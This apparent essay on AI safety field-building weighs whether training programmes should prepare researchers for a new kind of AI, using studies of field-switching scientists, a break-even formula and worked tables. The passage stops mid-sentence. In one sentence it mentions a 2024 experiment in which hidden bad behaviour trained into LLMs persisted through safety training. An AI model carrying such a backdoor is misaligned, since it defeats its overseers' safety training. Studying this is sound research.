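Scientists who moved to COVID-19 research wrote papers with 1.5 more authors than was typical in their fields, an increase of 28%, and worked with new collaborators unusually often. Larger teams and new collaborators were associated with better results, but the penalty appeared with or without them. It also appeared whether or not a paper acknowledged a grant, and among both younger and older researchers. A programme for safety researchers therefore shouldn't assume that bigger teams or more money will remove the penalty.

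Kao and Reinstein (2025) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that an outside evaluator had three concerns about an earlier version of the study. The evaluator thought that the study neglected the benefits of pivoting, that the rewards might come later, and that it should perhaps have compared fields instead of journals. Hill and colleagues answer the last two concerns well, because the penalty is similar whether they count citations over two, five or ten years, and it remains when they use 154 fields in place of journals.

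The study's main weakness as a guide for a training programme is that it measures the impact of papers, not how long researchers take to recover. A 40% lower chance of a hit could last for one paper or for ten. Citations also depend on reputation, so a newcomer's good paper may go unnoticed in the field. Being overlooked matters less to a safety researcher whose aim is to make a particular AI system safer.

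The study doesn't cover AI safety specifically, and its measure works poorly for computer science. Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, and the database treats each year's conference as a new journal, so researchers can seem to have moved when they haven't. The larger areas of computer science show the usual penalty, but three small ones are among the ten fields that don't.

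### How long a change of field takes

Mathematics provides a direct measure of how long retooling takes. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, about a third of them to the United States. They were strongest in certain fields, and Americans in those fields began moving to other fields. *Cognitive Mobility* (Borjas and Doran, 2015) used American mathematicians' publication records to measure the time between each paper and the next.

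Even before 1992, mathematicians' papers in fields they had never published in took about nine months longer than their other papers. The total wait for a mathematician's first paper outside the group of fields they had trained in (Soviet-style or American-style) averaged 2.2 to 2.3 years, compared with a normal gap between papers of about a year or less.

After 1992, mathematicians leaving the Soviet-style fields for the first time took 5.1 years to make the change, more than twice as long as before. Borjas and Doran suggest the delay grew because many of them were trying to enter the same new areas at once. But they point out that the cause could run the other way, since mathematicians who had stopped producing papers could have moved because they were stuck. The delay was shorter for mathematicians who had been more productive before the influx.

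If a new kind of AI arrived, most of the safety field might also try to switch to it at once, and researchers would have to wait for the few people able to teach them. But mathematicians were competing for a limited number of jobs and journal pages, whereas a new kind of AI would create many safety problems that nobody had tried to solve.

Other studies find that established researchers take longer to produce work when they move into new topics or fields. A summary of research on winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, reports that they published less after winning. NBER's *Prizes and Productivity* attributes about half of the decline to their greater willingness to try unfamiliar topics, which take longer to write about. In interviews for *Prominent but Less Productive* (2015), scholars who had trained in a second field after getting tenure in their first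 also said their work took longer, partly because they had to think through the concerns of two disciplines.

Physicists are the main counter-example. In *Become a better you*, Yu, Szymanski and Jia (2021) studied 14,726 of them and found no link between how far they changed research direction and how fast they published. Those who made bigger changes tended to gain more citations.

This is less reassuring than it sounds. The study includes only people with at least 16 papers, so it misses anyone who changed field and then published too little, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. It also compares a physicist's average speed over one set of eight papers with their average over another, which could easily hide a slow first year. The physicists also probably changed direction gradually over their careers, which a safety researcher with a deadline couldn't do.

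Trainees may find the change harder than senior researchers do. Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, found that scientists who switched often in the first 12 years of their careers tended to be less productive, while those who switched often later tended to be more productive. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* similarly found that when biomedical researchers became more specialised, by a typical amount for the field, their papers received about 25% more citations, and the benefit was larger for people earlier in their careers. Neither result proves that switching lowers productivity or citations. In Borjas and Doran's data, younger and less productive mathematicians were the most likely to change field, so struggling may have led to switching.

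The Simons Foundation's *Pivot Fellowship* gives a more practical benchmark for how long retooling takes. It pays academics with strong records to spend a year in a mentor's laboratory learning a new discipline. According to the foundation's *Applications Open for Next Class of Pivot Fellows* (2026), fellows may then be invited to apply for up to $1.5 million to do research in that discipline. So the foundation expects a year of full-time, mentored training to prepare a good researcher to lead a project in a new field. Moving from one kind of AI to another should usually be easier, since safety researchers already know how to program, run experiments on AI and think about misalignment.

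All these estimates count from when a person decides to move, and many scientists need a lot of persuading. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied which biomedical scientists applied when the US National Institutes of Health offered grants for research on particular topics, typically with $2–3 million available per competition. According to Myers's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), scientists would need to expect roughly $4 million to be willing to change their work by 30%. Grant winners shifted towards the funder's topic, but the effect faded after four to five years.

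Similarity to a scientist's existing work mattered far more than money. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top percentile for similarity had about 100 times as much effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile.

These figures reflect scientists' reluctance to change fields as well as the difficulty of doing so. A scientist with a good laboratory and a reputation has much to lose by leaving and no urgent reason to do it. That reluctance can vanish in an emergency, as it did when thousands of scientists wrote about COVID-19 within a year of its discovery. Safety researchers would probably move quickly too if everyone agreed that a new kind of AI was about to become dangerous. But if experts still disagreed about whether it mattered, as they do now about brain-like AI, some researchers could delay retooling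 by months.

### Past moves in AI safety

AI safety has already been through one change of about this size. In the mid-2010s, many of its experiments used reinforcement-learning agents that played video games or controlled simulated robots but couldn't read or write. Other researchers worked on abstract theory. When LLMs became the leading systems, people from both groups switched to studying them.

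In June 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training such agents from human judgement. A person watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better one, and the agent learned from many such choices. In September 2019 an OpenAI team applied the same idea to GPT-2, an early LLM. Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown worked on both projects. The two papers are 27 months apart, but OpenAI had announced GPT-2 only seven months before the second.

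Jan Leike, who also worked on the 2017 method, moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in January 2021 to lead its alignment research. A year later OpenAI announced that it had used the method to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, from human judgements. Evan Hubinger was known mainly for theoretical work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute when he moved to Anthropic around the start of 2023. In January 2024 he and a large team published an experiment in which hidden bad behaviour they had trained into LLMs persisted through safety training.

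These cases suggest that a strong researcher can produce important work on a new kind of AI within 7 to 12 months. Most of that time went into the research, so the retooling must have taken less. Much of a method can also transfer, as the one based on human judgement did when it went from simulated robots to chatbots with its central idea intact.

But the people who made these moves are among the most successful in the field, and they joined companies that already employed experts on LLMs. For example, one of GPT-2's creators worked on the 2019 experiment. A list like this also leaves out researchers who tried to make the same change and gave up. An average graduate of a training programme, working outside a company, could well have taken twice as long. These moves also happened before AI agents could do much of a researcher's programming.

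### Whether AI assistants shorten the change

An AI assistant can explain an unfamiliar paper, translate one field's vocabulary into another's and write code with tools its user has never learned. That should make it easier to change fields, and more scientists are doing so. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. In 2025, 35.5% of them published in a field that was new to them, compared with 30.4% in 2022. The 2025 figure was 23% higher than the earlier trend predicted.

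The increase in how far scientists moved came mainly from experienced researchers. Their average pivot size rose from 0.223 to 0.256, while junior researchers' average barely changed. If AI is responsible, it may help most when the user already knows what good research looks like, and trainees know the least about that.

It isn't clear that AI is responsible, though. Scientists whose papers showed more signs of AI writing were already moving between fields more often before 2023, although the difference grew afterwards. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) compared each US grant proposal with the same scientist's proposals from the previous two years. Proposals with more signs of AI involvement differed no more from the scientist's earlier work. Proposals describe what people intend to do, and reviewers may prefer applicants to stay close to what they know,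 so both studies could be right. Neither measures how quickly anyone became productive in a new field.

One guide to how much AI assistants could speed up retooling is the 1.8-fold speedup from a newer model in METR's pilot. If every part of retooling sped up that much, a change that used to take nine months would take five. If only half the work sped up, the change would take seven months. The true effect could be larger, because METR compared two good assistants, while the mathematicians and the early LLM researchers had none.

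AI assistants will probably help least with what is most specific to a new kind of AI. Their training data would contain little about a system that had just appeared, and nobody would yet know which habits from LLM research were misleading. An assistant could read the available papers within minutes, but it might share its user's mistaken assumptions, since both had learned about safety from research on LLMs. If AI systems designed the successor, however, they would know more about it than any human, and researchers would have to decide how far to trust their explanations.

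### Mentors and tools on the first day

The Simons Foundation's fellows learn from somebody who already works in the field, and the foundation gives each mentor $50,000 for research. If a new kind of AI came from a small, obscure group, as Byrnes expects of brain-like AI, the only possible mentors would be the people building it and a few outsiders who had studied the idea in advance. The builders would be busy, but one outsider who already understood the system might help 20 others retool faster.

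If a leading company developed the new AI and it resembled an LLM with a better memory, the company's own safety team could learn about it during development and might finish retooling before the public heard of it. Graduates working elsewhere would start later and might have to wait for access.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but, worried about misuse, didn't release the full model until November. Outside researchers who wanted to examine the full model's internals therefore had to wait nine months, however well prepared they were. A hedge can't prevent this kind of delay, so a director should not count it as retooling time a hedge could save.

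Tools are less of an obstacle than mentors. Software for running behavioural tests and storing the results needs only a connection to the new system. Tools for examining a model's internals would need more rebuilding, although coding agents can now do much of that work. It is harder to check that a tool's results mean the same thing on the new system. A detector that catches 95% of bad behaviour in LLMs might catch only 20% in another kind of system, and measuring this requires examples of bad behaviour that researchers have already verified by other means.

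### A range for retooling time and lost output

A reasonable estimate of retooling time is 3 to 18 months, with a central estimate of about nine months. Nine months matches the extra time mathematicians needed to produce a paper in a new field. It is a little less than the year the Simons Foundation allows for a change of discipline, and more than the best LLM researchers seem to have needed. AI assistance could shorten the time, but most trainees' inexperience could lengthen it. Three months is plausible if the new system is similar to today's LLMs and tools and mentors are available from the start. Retooling could take 18 months if the system is very different, there are hardly any mentors, and many people are trying to learn about it at once.

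Transfer is harder to estimate because nobody has measured it for safety researchers. Scientists' chance of a hit falls by 40% when they enter a new broad field, which suggests a central estimate of 60%. The most extreme pivots produce 30% as many hits as the smallest, so 30% is a reasonable low estimate. For someone who runs behavioural tests on a system similar to an LLM, 80% seems more likely. The first two estimates assume that a researcher's usefulness falls in proportion to their chance of writing an outstanding paper, which is only a rough guide.

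If usefulness recovers at a steady rate, the loss is

output lost = (1 − s) × R ÷ 2,

where s is transfer and R is retooling time in years. The division by two is there because the researcher is, on average, halfway back to full productivity during the recovery.

| Situation | Transfer | Retooling time | Researcher-years lost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close relative of today's LLMs, with mentors and tools ready | 80% | 3 months | 0.03 |
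| Central estimate | 60% | 9 months | 0.15 |
| Very different system, few mentors, many people moving at once | 30% | 18 months | 0.53 |

The losses range from a little over a week of full-time work to about six months, with a central estimate of eight weeks. They would be twice as large if people stayed at their initial level until the end of the period and then recovered all at once. That might happen if they had to master a new theory before doing anything useful.

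The formula also assumes that the deadline comes after the recovery. If the deadline comes first, people lose less work in total but a larger share of what they could still have done. With two years left when the new kind of AI arrives, a researcher loses about 8% of the remaining work in the central case and 26% in the worst case. With six months left, the losses are 27% and 58%.

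## Working out whether the hedge pays

A director considering a hedge has to compare a definite loss of research now with a possible saving of research later. The rule below expresses both in the same unit. It is a simple model made for this decision, not a published result, and the numbers in the worked example are illustrative.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a new kind of AI arrives and one researcher has already trained for it as a hedge. A colleague who trained only on today's systems loses a share of each month's output until they have retooled, but the hedged researcher doesn't. The head start, g, is that share multiplied by the retooling time, or by the time left before the deadline if that is shorter.

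A researcher-year at that point may be worth more or less than one today, so the director multiplies g by v, the value of a researcher-year then relative to one now. The head start also depends on two probabilities. One is m, the match. The other is p, the chance that a new kind of AI arrives after training ends and before the deadline. The hedge pays when the product of all four exceeds L, the near-term output it costs:

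p × m × v × g > L.

Dividing both sides by m × v × g gives the value of p above which the hedge pays:

p > L ÷ (m × v × g).

If the right-hand side is more than 1, the hedge isn't worth making, even if a new kind of AI is certain to arrive in time.

### From dates to probabilities

The simplest way to estimate p is to give each event a constant yearly rate, s for the new kind of AI and d for the deadline. A rate of 0.1 means roughly a 10% chance in any year, if the event hasn't happened yet. If the median deadline is M years away, d is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by M.

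For the hedge to be useful, neither event can happen during the training. If training lasts τ years, the chance of that is e^(−(s + d)τ), where e is about 2.718. One of the two events then has to come first, and the chance that it is the new kind of AI is its share of the combined rate, s ÷ (s + d). Multiplying the two chances gives

p = e^(−(s + d)τ) × s ÷ (s + d).

The same assumption gives the length of the head start. The chance that the deadline is still ahead t years after the new kind arrives is e^(−dt). Adding up this chance over every moment of the retooling time, R, gives the average time for which the hedged researcher has an advantage:

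expected time = (1 − e^(−dR)) ÷ d.

This is always less than R, because the deadline sometimes comes before retooling ends. Multiplying it by the share of output lost gives g.

### A worked example

Suppose that s is 0.1, retooling takes a year, people lose 60% of their output that year, and a researcher-year after the change is worth three of today's. Training ends six months from now. A general hedge takes up eight weeks of that time (L = 0.15) and has an 80% chance of fitting whatever kind of AI arrives. A specialist hedge takes up all six months (L = 0.5) and has a 30% chance.

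With a median deadline of two years, d is 0.35. The chance that neither event happens in the first six months is 0.80, and the chance that the new kind then comes first is 0.22, so p is their product, 0.18. The expected time is 0.85 years, and g is 60% of that, or 0.51. The table repeats the calculation for a median of 12 years.

| | General hedge, 2-year median | General hedge, 12-year median | Specialist hedge, 2-year median | Specialist hedge, 12-year median |
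|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term output lost (L) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Match (m) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Head start (g) | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Chance of a new kind in time (p) | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| p needed to break even | 0.12 | 0.11 | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| Expected gain (p × m × v × g) | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Does it pay? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A nearer deadline hurts the hedge mainly because it gives a new kind of AI less time to appear, which greatly lowers the p that the director can expect. It also shortens the head start, but that only slightly raises the p that the hedge needs.

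Even where the general hedge is worthwhile on average, it usually turns out to be useless. With the two-year median, there is a 14% chance that a new kind of AI arrives in time and the hedge fits it. Otherwise, the trainee has given up eight weeks for nothing. The hedge is still worthwhile on average because, when it does help, the benefit is worth ten times as much as those eight weeks.

### The value of a researcher-year after the change

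The least certain input is v. *slowing ai crunch time* judges the last stretch before powerful AI to be roughly more valuable than the time before it, partly because governments and companies will be more aware of the risks, though it does not say by how much. But the field will be more crowded by then, so one more person should matter less.

Forethought suggests that each year of safety research could be worth more if it addresses a new kind of AI, because the danger could be larger. Today's models learn a great deal about human values from text before anyone trains them to act, which may make them unusually safe. A system that learned from scratch by winning strategy games would probably be much harder to align.

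Byrnes's *“Endgame safety” for AGI* argues against relying on late work. Researchers near the end will know more about how AGI works and may have early versions to test, but they will be under severe time pressure. Some conceptual research takes years however many people work on it. A researcher who can reproduce a dangerous failure may still not know how to fix it, or the only fix may be to start again with a different design. These problems lower v for anyone who begins late. Byrnes also points out that an organisation that suddenly hires very large numbers of people will have to take some who need a lot of training, which is a reason to train a few in advance.

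*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015) gives a formula for estimating v. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the work done. The value of an extra year of work is then proportional to 1/x, where x is the total relevant work people will have done by the time they need the solution. So v is the total work for today's systems divided by the total for the new kind of system.

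Suppose safety work on LLMs will total 3,000 researcher-years by the deadline. If a third of that work also applies to a new kind of AI, and researchers add 100 researcher-years after the new kind arrives, the total for the new kind is 1,100 and v is 2.7. v falls to 1.2 if 80% of the LLM work applies, and rises to 7.5 if 10% does.

The example's v of 3 therefore amounts to a guess that about a third of LLM safety research would carry over. People who expect most of it to carry over should use a v close to 1. They should also use a smaller g, since researchers who can reuse their old results probably need less retooling.

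The rule can count near-term output at full value even if a new kind of AI later arrives. Using the same figures, if a third of a researcher-year carries over and each year is worth 2.7 times as much, the work keeps about 90% of its value.

Cotton-Barratt's own results show how much such estimates can vary. He compared safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years later, and asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for the inputs. Five of them estimated how much total work the later problem would receive, and their answers ranged from 1.4 to 30 times the total for the early problem. With the median answers, work on the early problem was about three times as valuable as work on the later one. In a second model, where work today attracts more work later, work on the later problem was about 50% more valuable. Replacing one researcher's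 estimates with another's could also reverse the conclusion.

### Where the general hedge stops paying

The general hedge has only a small advantage under the two-year median. If s is 0.03 instead of 0.1, p falls to 0.07, well below the 0.12 the hedge needs. The table gives the lowest value of each input at which the general hedge breaks even, with the other inputs kept as in the example.

| Input | Value in the example | Lowest value, 2-year median | Lowest value, 12-year median |
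|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly rate of a new kind (s) | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.007 |
| Match (m) | 80% | 55% | 15% |
| Value of a later researcher-year (v) | 3 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| Retooling time (R) | 12 months | 8 months | 2 months |
| Share of output lost while retooling | 60% | 41% | 11% |

The general hedge would still be worthwhile with a 12-year median even if any one of these inputs were badly wrong. With a two-year median, several modest errors together are enough to make it not worthwhile, such as a match of 70%, a v of 2.6 and people losing 52% of their output.

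The two-year threshold for s is close to one plausible estimate of s. The rule of thumb in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* implies a current rate of 1 in 16 (0.06) for an advance as big as modern deep learning and 1 in 9 (0.11) for one as big as the transformer. So if only a change on the scale of deep learning would force researchers to retool, the general hedge roughly breaks even. Any delay between an invention and its widespread use would push the hedge below break-even.

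An 80% match is also optimistic, because an understanding of the alignment problem is less flexible than resources like money and political influence. Ord uses those as examples of general-purpose resources, which Ord argues are least affected by uncertainty about the future because people can apply them to whatever turns out to matter. At a match of 50%, the hedge is still worthwhile under the 12-year median but not under the two-year one.

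Some recent forecasts imply a median earlier than two years. The middle of Lifland and colleagues' range for TED-AI puts the median about 13 months away. Mowshowitz quotes Lifland as very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3–12 months, though Mowshowitz himself thinks the point of no return is unlikely to come in 2027. With a median of one year, p is 0.08, below the 0.14 required for the general hedge to break even. The hedge breaks even at a median of about a year and a half.

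The most important test is of retooling. The example's 60% loss for a whole year is 0.6 researcher-years, slightly more than the worst case estimated from other sciences (0.53). The next table uses the three earlier estimates instead, averaging each loss over the retooling time.

| Situation | Average share lost | Retooling time | p needed, 2-year median | p needed, 12-year median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
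| Close relative of today's LLMs | 10% | 3 months | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Central estimate | 20% | 9 months | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Very different system | 35% | 18 months | 0.15 | 0.12 |

With the central estimate, the eight-week general hedge breaks even under the two-year median only if p is at least 0.47, but p is 0.18. To break even at that p, it would have to take no more than three weeks of work. Under the 12-year median, it gains more researcher time than it takes. If the two medians are equally likely, the hedge gains 0.13 researcher-years on average, slightly less than the 0.15 it takes.

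If the new system is a close relative of today's, retooling is so quick that the hedge isn't worth eight weeks under either deadline. If the system is very different, the hedge is worthwhile under both deadlines in the table, but those results keep s at 0.1, and very different systems should appear less often. With s at 0.06, p is 0.12 under the two-year median, below the 0.15 needed. But less of today's research would carry over to such a system, so v should be higher. With v at 5, p only has to reach 0.09, and the hedge is worth it again. A director who changes one of these inputs should usually change the others too.

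### When only three months remain

So far, the time left after a new kind of AI arrives has depended only on d, but its arrival could itself bring the deadline closer. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that the window between AI automating AI research and the arrival of uncontrollably powerful superintelligence might be a year or less. If AI designed the new system during that window, researchers would have little time to study it.

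If only three months remain, the hedged researcher is ahead for at most 0.25 years, so g falls to 0.15 (60% of 0.25). The general hedge then needs a p above 0.42, so it fails under the two-year median but is still worthwhile under the 12-year one, where p is 0.59. The specialist hedge would need a p of 3.7, so it fails under both.

This result depends heavily on v. Under the two-year median, the general hedge would be worthwhile if a researcher-year in the short window were worth at least seven researcher-years today. That is conceivable if only a handful of people understand the system and its developers listen to them. But in *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects a new paradigm to go from seeming irrelevant to taking over before anyone deploys it, even inside the organisation that built it. Safety researchers elsewhere might then never get to work on it, in which case their head start would be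 worth little.

### What would make the specialist hedge pay

With a two-year median, the specialist hedge in the example would have to return about six times as much to break even. A better match alone wouldn't be enough, because the match would have to be above 100%. A longer retooling time alone wouldn't be enough either, because the deadline usually comes too soon for the extra time to matter. If only v changed, it would have to be about 18, which by Cotton-Barratt's formula and the figures above would mean that only about 2% of LLM safety research carried over.

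The hedge is more promising with the 12-year median. It breaks even if the match rises from 30% to 49%, if v rises from 3 to 4.9, or if retooling takes 20 months. Cutting the training to 16 weeks would also be enough, if the shorter course had the same match and saved as much retooling.

The invented estimates used earlier gave a course on brain-like AI a match of 22%, which is too low for the hedge to be worthwhile. For a director who gives brain-like AI a 40% chance of being the successor, the match is 45%, which is still slightly too low. For one who gives it an 80% chance, the match is 75%. The hedge then needs a p of 0.38 and is comfortably worthwhile under the 12-year median, but under the two-year median it would need a v above 7.

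The rule may undervalue specialists because it counts only their own work, and they could also help others retool. Suppose one specialist teaches 20 colleagues, saving each a tenth of the output they would have lost. Together, those savings are worth twice the specialist's own head start, so the total gain triples. The specialist hedge is then worthwhile under the 12-year median, because it gains 0.92 researcher-years and uses 0.5. For the hedge to be worthwhile under the two-year median, the specialist would have to save each colleague about a quarter of their loss.

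This argument justifies training a few specialists, but not many. Twenty specialists who each teach 20 people would need 400 students, and AI safety had only about a thousand full-time workers in 2025. The argument also assumes that the specialists can teach and that researchers know whom to ask.

### What the rule leaves out

Constant yearly rates are convenient but not very realistic. With a median of 12 years, they imply a 10% chance of the deadline within 1.8 years and a 90% chance within 40. The forecast that Ord gave Forethought has the same median but reaches 10% after three years and 90% after 100. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a log-normal distribution, which allows for a small chance that AI takes ten times as long as expected. Under that distribution, the longer the world goes without AGI, the longer the remaining wait is likely to be, whereas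 constant rates keep the expected wait the same. Both alternatives make a late deadline more likely, which favors the hedge if people remember what they learned from it.

The rule assumes that the hedge keeps its value however long trainees wait to use it. If 20% of its remaining value disappeared each year, because trainees forgot what they had learned or the ideas became outdated, the last part of the formula for p would become s ÷ (s + d + 0.2). Under the two-year median, the general hedge would almost exactly break even. Under the 12-year median, its effective p would fall from 0.59 to 0.26, still more than twice the p it needs to break even.

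The rule also doesn't consider whether a later cohort could provide the hedge instead, which matters most when the deadline is far away. Models of when to spend money on AI safety do compare different years. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a toy model to recommend spending at most about 3% of funds a year if the median date for AGI is around 2050, and 5% a year for the first decade if the median is ten years away. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) tentatively recommend spending at least 5% a year, and up to 35% in some cases.

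Those results don't transfer directly, because a programme can't save this year's trainee for later the way a funder can save money. A commenter on the toy model suggested treating training as investment, since it produces more labour later. The model's creator tried this, assuming a 20% annual return and a median date of 2050, and found that people should do nothing but build capacity until 2050. But the creator pointed out that someone who does research this year can also do research next year, so a model that treats labour as money that disappears when spent has to be adjusted.

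#### Dependence between the two dates

The formula for p treats the arrival of a new kind of AI and the deadline as unrelated. A director can account for the link between them by averaging the hedge's gain over two views of which kind of AI causes the deadline.

Suppose that in the first view, LLMs bring about the deadline in a median of two years, and s is 0.03. The general hedge then gains 0.08 researcher-years. In the second view, only a new kind of AI can bring about the deadline, s is 0.1, and the deadline comes a year after the new kind of AI arrives. Nothing can end the wait early, so p is 0.95 and the hedge gains 1.37 researcher-years. With the example's other inputs, the hedge breaks even when the director gives the second view only about a 5% chance.

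This makes a little doubt about LLMs seem enough to justify the hedge, but it assumes trainees will remember the material for a long time, since the average wait for the new kind of AI is ten years. If the hedge loses 20% of its remaining value each year, the director must give the second view at least about a 24% chance for the hedge to be worthwhile. With no forgetting but only three months between the new kind's arrival and the deadline, the minimum is 27%.

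#### Lasting loss of work on today's systems

The example's L covers only the time spent on the hedge, but some trainees may never return to today's systems. If one in ten leaves for good, and the deadline comes exactly at the median, the average loss from the eight-week hedge rises from 0.15 researcher-years to 0.33 with two years left and 1.33 with 12. The general hedge is then worthwhile only if p is at least 0.27 with two years left or 0.95 with 12, so it fails in both cases. To be worthwhile, it must lose no more than about 4% of trainees with two years left, or 6% with 12.

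The rule undervalues the hedge, because people who leave don't stop working. If a new kind of AI arrives, they may have studied the relevant problems for years, but the rule counts only the usual head start. The field does, however, lose most of what they would have done if the new kind never arrives.

#### Diminishing returns

The rule gives the value of hedging one more trainee while everyone else's plans stay the same. This is nearly right for a single programme. In the earlier illustration, if all 100 trainees took the general hedge and it fitted the new kind of AI, their head starts would add 51 researcher-years to a total of 1,100. By Cotton-Barratt's formula, each added researcher-year would then be worth, on average, only about 2% less than the rule assumes.

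If every programme did the same, the effect would be much larger. Around 2,000 people were expected to train as research fellows in 2026, and their head starts would add about 1,000 researcher-years. Under the two-year median, the last person's hedge would then gain only 0.11 researcher-years, less than the 0.15 it used up. Even with the example's favourable inputs, after about 1,000 trainees each additional hedge uses more research time than it gains, so a director needs to know roughly how many people other programmes are already preparing.

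## Choosing the form and size of the hedge

A programme could prepare trainees for a new kind of AI with an eight-week theory course or six months of specialist study. It could also give everyone one week of training, wait and recruit experts from other fields, or hold money back to retrain its alumni. The table shows what each option would require from a programme with 100 places. The years of trainees' time are an upper limit on the research lost.

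| Form | What the programme gives up now | Must it guess the new kind in advance? | Are people ready when it arrives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general week for everyone | 1.9 years of trainees' time | No | Slightly |
| A year's training for nine specialists | 9 years of trainees' time | Yes | Yes, if the guess was right |
| Recruiting experts from other fields later | Some staff time | No | No |
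| Money held back to retrain 20 people | About $816,000 | No | No |
| No hedge | Nothing | No | No |

### What each form can do

A week of general training takes 0.02 researcher-years per person. With the central estimate of retooling time and a two-year median deadline, the eight-week course gains about 0.06, on the generous assumption that it spares people all of their retooling if it fits the new system. The single week is therefore worthwhile only if it removes about a third of the retooling loss, which is a lot for five days of teaching. With a 12-year median, it has to remove only about a tenth.

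One good use of the week would be for each trainee to list the features of LLMs that their project relies on, such as readable reasoning or weights that stay fixed after training, and then redesign the project for a system that lacks one of them. This exercise works whichever system arrives, though a week is too short to make anyone an expert.

Specialists know much more but take much longer to train. In *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), Kidd suggests that "connectors", who turn theoretical arguments into new lines of experiment, ideally need 12 to 24 months of support. Supporting nine of them would take 9 to 18 person-years. The job market has little demand for connectors, so someone who specialized in a kind of AI that is never built could struggle to find work.

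Theoretical ideas can also come to nothing when researchers don't have to make them concrete for an experiment. Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS, had seen this happen to many intriguing ideas, and said the programme's research output in its first two years had been somewhat disappointing. Ammann therefore wanted 10–15% of fellows to do experimental machine learning, but would worry about the programme's character if the share exceeded 20%. A mentor suggested 10–20%, since theorists pick up observations from experimenters and give them ideas. The same reasoning suggests that a mostly experimental programme should keep its few specialists in the same building as everyone else.

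Recruiting experts later avoids having to guess which kind of AI will emerge. If the new kind turned out to be brain-like, a programme could approach neuroscientists, who would already understand part of it. Kidd said in a January 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that new research directions should typically come from people who are already experts in another area. Kidd thought it would be counterproductive for someone who is good at advancing existing experiments to drop them and try to invent a paradigm.

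Funders can move quickly enough for this. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes a $10 million grant to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The funder approved it 12 days after the first conversation. But even with quick funding, the neuroscientists would still have to learn about misalignment, and the pivot penalty in other sciences suggests that their first work would be weaker than usual. If the transition lasted only a few months, they would arrive too late. A programme could save some of that time by inviting a few of them to visit now, so that it knew whom to call.

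Holding money back has a similar weakness. At Kidd's figure of $40,800 per additional fellow, a fund to retrain 20 people would take 20 places away from trainees today. If no new kind of AI appeared, the programme could spend the money on ordinary fellows later, as long as the deadline hadn't passed. But Coefficient Giving argues that resources are worth more today than in two years, because organisations need time to hire, plan and expand. It also expects philanthropic funding to grow. If it does, money will be easy to find when a new kind of AI arrives, but mentors who understand it will be scarce, and a reserve wouldn't prevent that shortage.

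A programme can reasonably choose not to hedge when skills transfer well, the deadline is close or other programmes already have specialists. Kidd told the podcast that the field's central research ideas are still its best bets. But a programme with nobody studying alternatives may be slow to notice when one starts to matter.

### The skill of framing problems

AFFINE's organisers give a reason for general training that applies even if no new kind of AI arrives. Developers can easily reward a model for solving a problem with a checkable answer, so AI should improve fastest at problems that somebody has already stated precisely. The organisers think most of alignment hasn't been stated that precisely yet, because researchers still lack good concepts for minds, goals and values. By default, companies will hand the work to AI systems anyway. Even if those systems are trustworthy, people will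 find it hard to judge intellectual work they couldn't do themselves, and the AI will be weakest at asking the right question. Progress would then depend on the few people who understand the problem well enough to frame it.

METR's experiments support the first part of this claim, since models did far better on checkable tasks than at designing useful evaluations. The forecast has weaker support, because AI is also improving at tasks that are hard to score. If AI's ability to frame problems lags by only a year, people who spend a year learning to do it will be ready just as their advantage disappears.

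Management could also become the scarce skill. Kidd expects AI agents to take over more of the technical work, leaving research short of people who can manage others and coordinate teams. MATS now has a track for founders and generalists, and describes organisational capacity as an increasingly important bottleneck. So someone could accept AFFINE's premise that AI will do the well-specified work and still conclude that trainees should learn management.

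The bigger objection is that nobody has measured whether a course can teach people to frame problems. AFFINE aimed to give newcomers a deep understanding of large parts of the alignment problem. Its organisers later wrote that a reasonable measure of success would be how freely participants came to think, but they couldn't measure that. They pointed instead to the number of whiteboards participants had filled, which is little evidence of how well they were thinking.

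A better test would be fairly easy to run. An organiser could give seminar graduates, and applicants who narrowly missed a place, the same messy record of strange behaviour by an AI system. Each person would write down the question they thought most worth investigating, and experienced researchers would rank the questions without knowing who wrote them. If the graduates' questions were no better, the case for the training would be much weaker.

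### How many specialists to train

A programme may have to divide its places between current-systems training and a specialist course. A simple rule gives the best share of specialists, x, if extra researchers bring logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of their number adds the same amount of progress. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that this is typical of fields with many unrelated, one-off problems, and cites drug approvals and the history of research as evidence. The rule also assumes that success matters equally whichever kind of AI arrives, and that specialists contribute nothing to work on today's systems.

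If no new kind of AI arrives, only the other trainees are useful, and the effective share of the workforce is 1 − x. If one does arrive, the specialists are fully useful and everyone else's usefulness falls to their transfer, t, which makes x + t(1 − x). With p as the chance of a new kind, the expected progress is

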